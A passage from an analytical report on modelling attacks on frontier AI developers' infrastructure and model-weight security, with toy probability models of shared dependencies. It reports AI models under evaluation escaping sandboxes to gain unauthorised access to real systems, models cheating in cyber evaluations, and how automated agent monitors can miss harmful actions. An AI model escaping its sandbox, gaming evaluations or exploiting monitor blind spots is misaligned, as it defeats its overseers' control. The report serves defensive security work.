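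This flexibility makes a failed search harder to interpret. With a complete static graph, the software can establish that no path in the model leads to a target. When a search through a partly generated graph finds nothing, there may be no path, or the search may have stopped too early. The CloudGoat scenarios can't be used to estimate how often a failed search has stopped too early, because each scenario has a solution by design.

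Systems also change without an attacker's help. Kubernetes replaces failed pods automatically, and an intruder who was only in the old pod loses that access. According to Engström, DynaMAL can represent cloud resources that move around. An intruder might need four more days on average to get from a pod to the database, while Kubernetes replaces the pod after two days on average. If both times are exponentially distributed, the intruder reaches the database before the pod is replaced only one time in three. In a static simulation, where the attacker keeps all access gained, the intruder would reach the database every time.

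## What the training and serving systems of a frontier AI developer share

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable models, rely heavily on cloud services and Kubernetes, so automatic modelling methods for those platforms would cover part of their systems. These developers also have an unusual asset to protect, their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

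The training and serving stack is the hardware, software and accounts a developer uses to train models and run them for users. An architecture model of it would have to include every system that handles the weights, as well as the components those systems share. Outsiders can reconstruct some of this from security reports, incident reports and job advertisements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published most or all of these kinds of material.

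### From the training cluster to the user

Developers train models on clusters of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described research systems built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Kubernetes distributing work among machines and Microsoft's Entra ID handling sign-in. OpenAI's infrastructure now spans several clouds, according to its job advertisement *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*. The advertisement lists the layers the security team protects, from firmware (the software built into hardware) up to Kubernetes and the connections that carry model weights.

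During training, the cluster regularly saves copies of the weights to storage. Engineers load a copy onto other machines to evaluate the model. In many tests the model acts as an agent and gets a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run code. Some of these tests use another company's systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment had given the models internet access, so a complete architecture model would have to include that environment.

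The serving fleet consists of the machines that run models for users. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists its main models as available through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The weights may not be in all of those clouds, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs elsewhere. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, ran in two Amazon clouds for classified material, where Anthropic didn't monitor how people used it. OpenAI's rules for running models in partner countries include a review before deployment, because some locations may be unsuitable for models with dangerous capabilities.

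A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so in an attack graph each additional location that stores them is another way into an OR step. One badly protected location can expose the weights even if the others are secure. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs and protection against insiders, but outsiders can't check how well the partners comply.

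### What is not public

Anthropic removes details from its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers. An entire appendix of its February Risk Report is redacted, and the description of how employees get access to weights is incomplete. Readers can't find out which machines can connect to each other, how many places hold the weights, who administers the cloud accounts, or whether systems in different clouds use the same sign-in service.

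Members of Congress have also had trouble getting such information. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complains that questions went unanswered, including one about which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

An outsider could therefore write much of an attack language for AI developers, but couldn't build an accurate instance model of any particular developer.

### Sign-in, cloud accounts and secrets

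One OpenAI team builds the identity systems that protect weights, customer data and other critical systems across several clouds, according to another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*. An administrator can use a central identity system to block a stolen account everywhere at once, but an intruder who takes over that system may be able to get into everything that relies on it. OpenAI collectively calls its sign-in systems, network proxies, access brokers and key management platforms a "security backbone".

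FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI protects its staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, physical security keys from a single supplier. Anthropic also requires physical keys. These keys work only on the genuine login page, so an employee can't give away access on a fake one. But programs often authenticate with an API key, a secret string that may work for anyone who has it.

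In one such case, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key for Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological information. Nobody took any weights, so a simulation that only models weight theft would count this as a complete success for the defender, even though outsiders had used a powerful model without one of its main safeguards.

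A company uses its cloud control accounts to create machines, set permissions and decide where data may go. An intruder who controls one of these accounts may not need to attack the machines individually. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour. It also blocks sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials.

Programs need somewhere to keep their passwords and keys. In 2024, OpenAI used key management services for this, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. These services are a shared dependency, but scattering secrets across scripts and files can be worse because it connects systems that look separate on a network diagram, as the stored credentials did in the attack on the Ukrainian power grid.

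### Cluster software, inference servers and chips

A developer's systems can depend on the same software even when they run in different clouds. Cilium is an open-source program that connects the parts of a Kubernetes cluster and controls the traffic between them. Cisco (2026) claims that Cilium underlies the managed Kubernetes services of every major cloud provider. Cisco sells products based on Cilium, so it has an interest in exaggerating Cilium's importance. But if the claim is even mostly right, a serious flaw in Cilium could weaken the separation between networks in all of a developer's clouds at once.

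Several inference servers, the programs that load a model and answer requests, have had the same flaw. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* described vulnerabilities in products from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Each could let an attacker run code on the server, because the software accepted network messages in a format that can contain executable code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* explains that the flaw spread when programmers copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

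A company that ran two of these servers to avoid depending on either could have had the flaw in both. An ordinary software inventory wouldn't have revealed the connection, because it lists products and not where their programmers got the code. The original flaw, in Meta's Llama framework, has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so a tool that derives attack times from severity would give different times depending on which score it used. Anthropic's security reports don't name the software that serves Claude, so the case is evidence of how such a dependency arises, but not that Anthropic had it.

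Inference servers use the GPUs through drivers, which depend on the chips' firmware. Machines in one cluster are likely to have the same driver and firmware versions, so a single flaw could affect many of them, just as one Windows flaw was behind 24 of the 40 takeovers in the MulVAL test. There seems to be no public report of an attack on a frontier developer through a driver or firmware.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted computing among six protections that OpenAI proposed in 2024. A chip would have to pass a cryptographic check of its identity and software before receiving the key to decrypt the weights. This would help against an intruder on the server, but all servers with the same chip would depend on the security of that chip's firmware.

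### Packages, build systems and staff devices

Software companies build their programs from packages that other people maintain, such as LiteLLM, which is widely used to pass requests from programs to AI models. In March 2026, Schaumann (2026) warned in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that a malicious version stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Underhill (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* that it took data from both development and production systems. According to Trend Micro, the malicious code looked for cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets and could spread within a cluster.

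Schaumann tentatively traces the compromise to an earlier compromise of Trivy, one of the two scanners that supplied data to ThreatCompute. Security scanners often have access to many systems so that they can inspect them, which makes a scanner a shared dependency of the systems it is meant to protect. But an attack graph built from a scanner's output usually has no node for the scanner itself.

In May 2026, a supply chain attack on TanStack, a common open-source library, affected OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* attributes it to TeamPCP, the criminal group that Trend Micro blames for the LiteLLM and Trivy compromises. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware reached two employees' devices, and the attackers got into some of the source code repositories those employees could use and stole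 a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers and phones use to recognise genuine OpenAI apps.

OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates and no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems. It still had to replace the certificates and make Mac users update their apps. By compromising two staff devices, the attackers put the signing process for several products at risk without needing to enter the system that builds those products.

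After an earlier incident with another package, OpenAI had started configuring its package managers to refuse very recent releases, which gives others time to discover malicious ones. This defense was suitable, but the two devices didn't have it yet. A modeller who marked it as active because OpenAI had adopted it would have missed the attack path. The probability that a defense is present has to reflect how far its rollout has progressed.

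Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff devices. This blocks much ordinary malware, but may be less effective against a malicious package that an approved programming tool loads. Anthropic also scans the packages it depends on and verifies signatures when it builds software.

An internal package service can also be a shared dependency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test exploited the package service that their sandboxes shared, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

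In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has since removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research environment. It has also designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. An attack simulation could test this design by treating each service as compromised in turn and checking what an attacker could reach from it.

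### AI agents with broad access

An AI agent that writes and runs code for an employee may have much of that employee's access. Human employees make different mistakes, but all sessions with the same agent run the same model. If a certain kind of message can mislead the model, or training has given it a harmful tendency, the problem may appear in many sessions at once.

Anthropic described its defenses against this in February 2026. Employees were supposed to review many commands before its coding agent ran them, but most let it make code changes and run simple commands automatically. As a second defense, a supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

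In a pilot test on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, the supervisor caught 91%. Its detection rate also depends on when the harmful action takes place, because each check includes the agent's earlier actions in the session. Suppose the supervisor selects 10% of actions at random to check. If 20 more actions follow the harmful one, the probability that at least one check includes it is 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89%. If the harmful action is the last in the session, that probability is 10%, and with a detection rate of 91% the supervisor would catch it 9% of the time. A simulation that used 91% for every harmful action would overstate the attacker's risk of being caught on a final action by a factor of about ten.

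The supervisor, the false-alarm filter, the program that wrote the summaries and the monitor that checked proposed changes to Anthropic's main code base were all Claude models, and so were the agents they monitored. If Claude models share a blind spot, a harmful action could pass every automated layer.

OpenAI's monitors had not covered the evaluations in which its models broke out. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with its stronger models. The first stage inspects the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious case appearing, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

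### The cryptography underneath

Encrypted connections, sign-in, signed software and stored secrets all depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately, had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have been there from the start and aren't programming mistakes. They don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and their critical systems sooner.

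The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which defenses would fail. Unlike with a flaw in Cilium or LiteLLM, changing supplier may not help, because competing products that use the same algorithm have the same weakness even if they share no code. A scanner that looks for known software flaws wouldn't report it.

### Which defenses may fail together

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights proposed five security levels, from SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In May 2025, Anthropic put into effect the ASL-3 standard from the safety policy it has had since 2023, and introduced more than 100 new controls to meet it. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically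 and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". A simulation of Anthropic's defenses would therefore need at least two attacker profiles, one inside the standard's scope and one outside it.

Anthropic listed ten notable controls for protecting weights in its February Risk Report. The table groups them by the components they probably rely on. Anthropic hasn't published these dependencies, so the grouping is an inference from how such controls usually work.

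| Shared component | Controls that probably rely on it |
|---|---|
| Sign-in system | Approval by a second employee; physical security keys; authorised devices only; hourly sign-in for privileged accounts |
| Cloud providers' access rules | Limits on where weights may be stored; rejection of requests from outside approved networks; hourly sign-in for privileged accounts |
| Network configuration | Limits on outgoing data; separation of networks; rejection of requests from outside approved networks |
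| Management software on staff devices | Approved programs only; authorised devices only |
| Central logs | Automated detection of unusual activity |

An attacker who steals one employee's password still has to get past all four controls in the first row, but one who takes over the sign-in system may bypass them all at once, because that system contains the records of who the employees are and which keys and devices belong to them. Some of these arrangements may have changed since February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) discusses a second report, which covers the period up to July.

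The limit on outgoing data is the most unusual of the ten controls, and Anthropic called it experimental in 2025. Because the weights can be several terabytes, the limit slows down a thief who has already got past other defenses. Copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours at a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A modeller would have to give this attack step a minimum duration, since an exponential distribution would let some simulated thieves finish in minutes.

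Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly someone notices the transfer. If detection took a week, as it did with OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face breach, the thief would have a complete copy at the higher speed but less than half of one at the lower. The limit also has to apply to every copy of the weights, including those in partners' clouds, because a thief would choose the fastest route.

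## A worked model: what the tools can and cannot express about shared dependencies

If an intruder took over Anthropic's sign-in system, several of the company's ten controls would probably fail together. A toy model of a similar system, using only invented numbers, shows how much such a shared dependency changes an attack simulation's result, and in which direction.

### Two clusters and one sign-in service

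Suppose a developer keeps its weights on two clusters. In any week, an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each cluster by attacking it directly. The attacker also has a 5% chance of taking over the one sign-in service that both clusters trust, and whoever controls the service controls both clusters. The three attacks succeed or fail independently.

In 5% of weeks, the service falls and both clusters fall with it. In the other 95%, the attacker takes both by direct attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and neither with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance of losing both is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 6.0%, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.81, or 23.1%.

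Now suppose each cluster has its own sign-in service, again with a 5% chance of falling. Each cluster still falls with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, but the two now fall independently.

| Outcome within one week (all numbers invented) | One shared service | Two separate services |
|---|---|---|
| A particular cluster falls | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| At least one cluster falls | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| Both clusters fall | 6.0% | 2.1% |

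Sharing the service makes the developer less likely to lose anything but more likely to lose everything. If s is the service's chance of being compromised and c is each cluster's chance of being compromised independently of the service, both probabilities change by s(1 − s)(1 − c)², which is just under four percentage points here. This amount is positive for any s and c between 0 and 1, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

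Someone who wants to steal the weights needs only one cluster. Against that attacker, a shared service is slightly safer than two separate ones, because there is only one service to attack. A modeller who drew two services where there is only one would overstate the risk of theft by about a sixth, which errs on the side of caution.

MAL can express either design. The simulation samples each attack step once per object in every run, so one service object gives the middle column of the table and two give the right-hand column. The 2020 version of coreLang that Katsikeas and colleagues describe has asset types for identities and credentials but none for a sign-in service. A modeller can represent the service as an application that runs under an identity with high privileges on both clusters, so an attacker who runs code in the application gets both clusters.

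Modelers can easily draw the wrong number of objects. For example, securiCAD let users save a group of assets as a reusable component. If someone saves a cluster together with its sign-in service and pastes the component twice, the model contains two sign-in services even if the real clusters share one, and nothing in the diagram looks wrong.

### When both defenses have to fail

In a variant of the model, two defenses replace the two clusters, an access check on the weights and a limit on outgoing data. Each has a 10% chance of failing under direct attack, and administrators manage both through the same sign-in service. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that a thief now needs both defenses to fail. Assuming independence gives a 2.1% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 6.0%.

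This error is dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is, and it grows with every defense the developer adds.

| Defenses the attacker has to defeat (all numbers invented) | Shared sign-in service | Calculated as if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.04% |

With the shared service, adding more defenses never brings the risk below 5%, because an attacker who controls the service doesn't have to defeat them one by one.

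Modeling the shared service as two separate services can also lead the developer to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the developer can afford either to halve the service's chance of falling or to halve the chance that each of two defenses fails under direct attack. With the shared service, improving the service cuts the thief's chance of success from 6.0% to 3.5%, while improving the defenses cuts it only to 5.2%. In the model with two separate services, improving both services lowers the thief's chance to 1.5%, and improving the defenses lowers it to 1.0%. A developer relying on that model would spend the money on the defenses and leave most of the risk in place.

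### One flaw on a hundred servers

Software creates the same kind of link. Suppose 100 servers run the same program, an attacker can reach all of them, and there is a 2% chance that the program has a flaw the attacker can use. The attacker compromises all 100 servers with probability 2% and otherwise none. If a model instead gives each server an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the probability that the attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%.

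The average loss is two servers in both cases, so the average alone doesn't show the difference. With independent flaws, the developer should expect to lose a server or two, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in ten thousand. With the shared flaw, the developer will probably lose nothing but may lose every server.

CySeMoL has an object called SoftwareProduct, which represents a program as its maker releases it, separately from the copies that run on particular machines. A user connects every copy to the same product. In the sampling method that Holm and colleagues describe, the tool draws the properties of each object once per sample, so all copies share the product's properties. Patching is modeled per machine, because "has all patches" is a defense of the installed operating system. This division is sensible because all copies share a flaw, but the patch may have reached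 only some of them.

The software also draws the success of each attack separately, which is less realistic. Suppose the weights sit behind two firewalls in series. Both are the same product, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and an exploit for that flaw works half the time. Drawing the two attempts separately gives the attacker a 2.5% chance (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) of passing both firewalls. But an exploit that works on one firewall will usually work on an identical one, so the true probability is close to 5%.

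The source code of coreLang also has a SoftwareProduct. When an attacker exploits a software vulnerability that the modeller has attached to a product, the attack continues to the product's "readApplication", "modifyApplication" and "denyApplication" steps, which carry the effect to the product's copies. To model the shared flaw, the modeller has to attach one vulnerability to the product, because attaching one to each of the 100 applications would reproduce the independent version.

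Hardware has no equivalent link in that code. One hardware object can have many vulnerabilities, but each vulnerability belongs to at most one hardware object, so a firmware flaw in 100 identical GPU servers becomes 100 separate vulnerabilities. This also distorts the timing. If the modeller specifies that the exploit takes effort, its duration follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 per day, or 100 days on average. A comment in the code says this distribution "needs to be reevaluated". The simulated attacker works on all 100 servers at once and, on average, breaks into the first after one day and the last after 519 days. A real attacker would develop the exploit once, in 100 days on average, and then use it on every server. The simulated attack is therefore 100 times too fast when the attacker needs only one server, as for theft, and about five times too slow when the attacker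 needs all of them, as for sabotage.

A user could draw the whole fleet as one hardware object, but then physical access to one machine would count as access to every machine. Giving hardware its own product type would be better.

Servers can also share a flaw without sharing access. A server that the attacker can't reach should stay uncompromised even if it has the flaw, so each copy needs an AND step that requires both the flaw and a connection.

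### The dependency that a fixed attacker profile hides

Two defenses face the same attacker even if they have no component in common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a path to the weights has five steps and an attacker has a 60% probability of completing each. The probability of completing the path is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

Suppose the 60% is an average over two equally likely kinds of attacker. A strong attacker completes each step with probability 90%, and a weak one with probability 30%. The strong attacker completes the path with probability 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, and the weak one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The average is 29.6%, almost four times the figure for the average attacker.

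Success at one step is evidence that the attacker is strong, which makes success at the next more likely. The probability that the attacker is strong rises from 50% to 75% after one completed step and to 90% after two. A fixed profile leaves out this update, so an attacker who has just defeated four defenses is considered no more capable than one who has yet to defeat any. CySeMoL makes the same mistake when it uses the mean of an uncertain success rate for each of its table entries, but the error from a fixed profile affects every step on the path.

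With alternative routes, using the average attacker overstates the probability of success instead. If any one of five steps is enough, the average attacker succeeds 99.0% of the time, but the mixture of strong and weak attackers succeeds only 91.6% of the time, because the weak ones often fail at all five.

CySeMoL users can't change the attacker, and P2CySeMoL users can change only the time available to the attacker. In MAL, the designer of an attack language could add an object that represents the attacker's skill, with a defense that is active in half of the runs and blocks the quick version of every attack step. coreLang already has quick and slower versions of exploitation, "exploitTrivially" and "exploitWithEffort", but the choice between them depends on the flaw, not the attacker.

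For decisions, it may be better to report the attacker profiles separately. A developer given figures of 59% for a strong attacker and 0.2% for a weak one knows which to worry about. The combined figure of 29.6% describes neither attacker and depends on a guess about how common strong attackers are.

### What a model of a frontier developer would leave out

The tools can represent a shared dependency once someone has entered it, but modellers don't know about many of these dependencies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an exercise in which its staff used AI models to search a pre-release version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. In two weeks they found several real ones, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A modeller who had drawn the platform before that discovery would have shown those users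 as separate identities.

Engineers who study equipment failures often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures will also affect its twin, even if they can't name the cause. In the toy model with two separate services, if a tenth of each cluster's 14.5% chance of being lost comes from an unnamed common cause, the chance of losing both rises from 2.1% to 3.2%. The tenth is a guess, but it is surely a better one than zero, which is what the model assumes when it leaves out unknown causes.

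The tools can model insiders only partly. The 2020 version of coreLang treats users as targets of deception and has no rule that lets them abuse legitimate access. The modeller can get around this by starting the attacker at an employee's identity, which shows how far that employee's permissions reach. Approval by a second employee becomes an AND step with two identities, and the simulation treats the colleague as another account to compromise. The success rates are harder to adapt. P2CySeMoL gives a professional penetration tester a 30% chance of deceiving a trained employee within five workdays, but a trusted colleague with a plausible request might do much better.

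A state attacker's chances of success are also hard to quantify. coreLang can represent a break-in at a data centre, since an attacker with physical access to a location can connect to the machines there. But the tools' success rates describe a penetration tester, and a state may have unpublished exploits, recruited staff and influence over suppliers. For such an attacker, it is probably more useful to assume that every attack step in the model succeeds and look only at which steps lead to which others.

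CySeMoL covers theft poorly, but coreLang distinguishes information from data, which helps in modelling theft of weights. A modeller can represent the weights as one information object and each stored copy as a data object, so that an attacker needs to steal only one copy. But under the published rules, an attacker with access to an application can try to read its data immediately, and reading takes no time. A modeller has to extend the language to represent the hours or days that a limit on outgoing data would add.

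A calculated time to compromise mostly leaves out defenders' responses. mal-lang, the MAL project's GitHub page, suggests using simulations to guide protective actions during an attack. For a frontier developer, the defending programs in the MAL Simulator would have to train with realistic delays and with false and missed alerts. Training with such alerts helped in the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues.

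### AI agents in simulated networks

The success rates in the KTH tools came mostly from questions about human attackers, but AI agents now do much of the same work. AISI tests them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, another simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

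With only ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%. Still, if all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the model would need a 98.4% chance of success on each to complete them in a row 60% of the time. If only five were uncertain, it would need about 90% on each of those, the same as the invented strong attacker.

The agents started inside the network and faced no defenders, so these results are a poor guide to attacks on a monitored company. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance (another invented figure) of raising an alert that ended the attack, only 19% of attacks would avoid every alert, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. If all the alerts depended on one central log and the attacker could switch it off at the start, the rate would return to 60%.

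Agents do worse in some other tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, some protected by defensive software or accompanied by decoys. GPT-5.5 was the best of six systems and completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the initial break-in, or 46.3% with more specific hints. The systems gave different results from run to run, set off decoys and often failed to complete long chains of attacks. Agents' success evidently depends heavily on the network and its defenses, so a single rate for all AI attackers would be as crude as one for all human attackers.

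Any such rate also goes out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the easiest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time. These tasks aren't attack steps in any of the attack simulation models, but if step rates rose by the same amount, the chance of completing a path of three independent steps would rise from 0.3% to 25%.

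In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured in human expert time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the older pace, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a table of rates that developers revise annually would be well out of date for much of the time.

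Attackers don't need the leading companies' newest models for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind them. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2.

At such prices an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, and if a model always stalls at the same step, more attempts won't help. On a live network, repeated failures would also give the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

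### Faster work, but the same waiting

AI shortens some parts of an attack more than others. According to Digital Today, which covered AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to analyse a program in a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours, which makes it roughly 70 times faster. Dividing every duration in an attack language by 70 would be wrong, though, because much of an attack is waiting.

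| Part of an attack | Human attacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a program to find a way in | 12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Wait for an employee to open a file (invented) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Copy two terabytes at 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| Total | 128 hours | 116 hours |

The total falls by only 9%. If the path instead consisted of five technical tasks like the one in the first row, it would shrink from 60 hours to 52 minutes. A defense that makes the attacker wait, such as a limit on outgoing data, therefore keeps its value against a faster attacker, while a defense that only makes the attacker work harder may lose most of it. An attack language should separate working time from waiting time and let the attacker profile change them separately. (An agent that writes more convincing emails might shorten the wait for the employee too, but not by a factor of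 70.)

MAL assumes an attacker who follows every path at once. AI agents fit this assumption better than people do, because even a lone intruder can start another copy of an agent at each fork in the graph.

Researchers who want to turn test results into rates will have to read the records of the attempts. According to AISI, models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the answer through a shortcut hasn't shown that the attack works. The limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) also matters. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating task length and up to 100 million on its simulated networks, where it expected results to keep improving with more.

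Attack simulations may soon need quite different attack steps for human testers and AI agents. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. If an attacker had such a model, the time to find a new flaw, as used in the Idaho formula, would depend on how much computing power the attacker could buy.

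### What an attack language for AI developers would need

Nobody seems to have published a MAL language, or a similar probabilistic model, for the infrastructure of an AI developer. KTH's list of MAL papers includes languages for vehicles, power systems and company IT, but none for AI. The nearest published work is *SoK* (2024), which covers compound AI systems, where models work together with other software and hardware. It sorts known attacks on these systems by the stages in MITRE ATT&CK and identifies the assets at stake and the components each system has to trust. A designer could start from those lists, but *SoK* doesn't provide rules for calculating how an attack spreads.

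coreLang could supply the ordinary machines, networks and accounts, and KTH's AWS language much of the cloud. The incidents and shared components at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest what a designer would have to add.

| Addition to the language | Reason |
|---|---|
| Weights with a size, and copies that take time to transfer | A thief needs one copy, but a large one |
| Sign-in services, cloud control accounts and key stores, linked to everything that trusts them | One takeover can defeat several defenses |
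| Product types for hardware, firmware and copied code | One flaw can affect a whole fleet, or rival programs |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Products from different suppliers can fail together |
| Packages, build systems and the instruction files of AI agents | A malicious release reaches everyone who installs it |
| AI agents and monitors, linked to the model they run on | Copies of one model can share a weakness |
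| Test sandboxes as starting points | The attacker may be a model under evaluation |
| Defenses with a rollout share, and alerts that can be late or false | A new defense may not be on every device yet |
| Attackers with a skill level, a budget and a date | Success rates differ widely and change within months |

Instruction files show why such rules need care. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* describes attackers who publish harmless copies of genuine "skill" files, which give AI agents instructions, and make them malicious only after many people have installed them. An agent then follows the new instructions with whatever permissions it has. If a designer adds a defense in which someone reviews each file, the review has to cover every later change as well as the original file, because the file is still harmless when it is installed.

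Whether monitors run on the same model can matter just as much. Two independent monitors that each caught 91% of attacks, as Anthropic's supervisor did in its pilot test, would both miss 0.8% of them. If they ran on the same model and missed exactly the same attacks, the second monitor would add nothing and both would miss 9%.

### Comparing designs without quoting the percentages

Building an instance model could be worth the work even if the developer had to keep it secret. Suppose that, in the toy model, the service's chance of falling is between 1% and 10% and each cluster's own chance is between 5% and 20%. With a shared service, the chance of losing both clusters then ranges from 1.2% to 13.6%. Using two separate services lowers that chance in every case, so the developer can compare the designs without knowing the exact probabilities.

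The comparison assumes that each separate service is as secure as the shared one, which is doubtful if the same staff have to look after both. With the original numbers, separate services would stop being better at preventing the loss of both clusters if each had a 16% chance of being compromised, more than three times that of the shared service. A security team may well be able to judge whether splitting the service would weaken it that much, even if nobody on the team could defend the 5% estimate for the shared service. The team would also have to decide which loss matters, because splitting the service increases the risk of theft of the weights, where one cluster is enough, even if both halves are as strong as the original.

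Even without probabilities, the attack graph can also show which single takeovers are enough for an attacker to succeed. In the toy model, an attacker who wants both clusters must either take over the sign-in service or attack each cluster directly. In a model of a real developer, a list of the single components whose takeover would let an attacker reach the weights would be useful even if every rate were wrong, and it may be the best available result when modelling state attackers.

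These comparisons fail if the model lacks a link. The developer in the earlier example chose the wrong repair because its model represented one service as two, and better estimates of the 5% and 10% wouldn't have helped. Before comparing designs, the security team should look for dependencies shared by parts that the model treats as separate, perhaps with the help of AI models, as AISI did on its own platform.

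The case against quoting the percentages is even stronger. Nobody has checked rates like these against attacks on an AI developer, and at Baltic Cyber Shield the experts' prediction was more than twice the observed success rate. A developer that told a regulator there was a 0.3% chance of all three of its defenses failing would be relying on such rates and assuming that the defenses fail independently. In the toy model, where every rate is correct by definition, a shared sign-in service makes the true probability 17 times higher.
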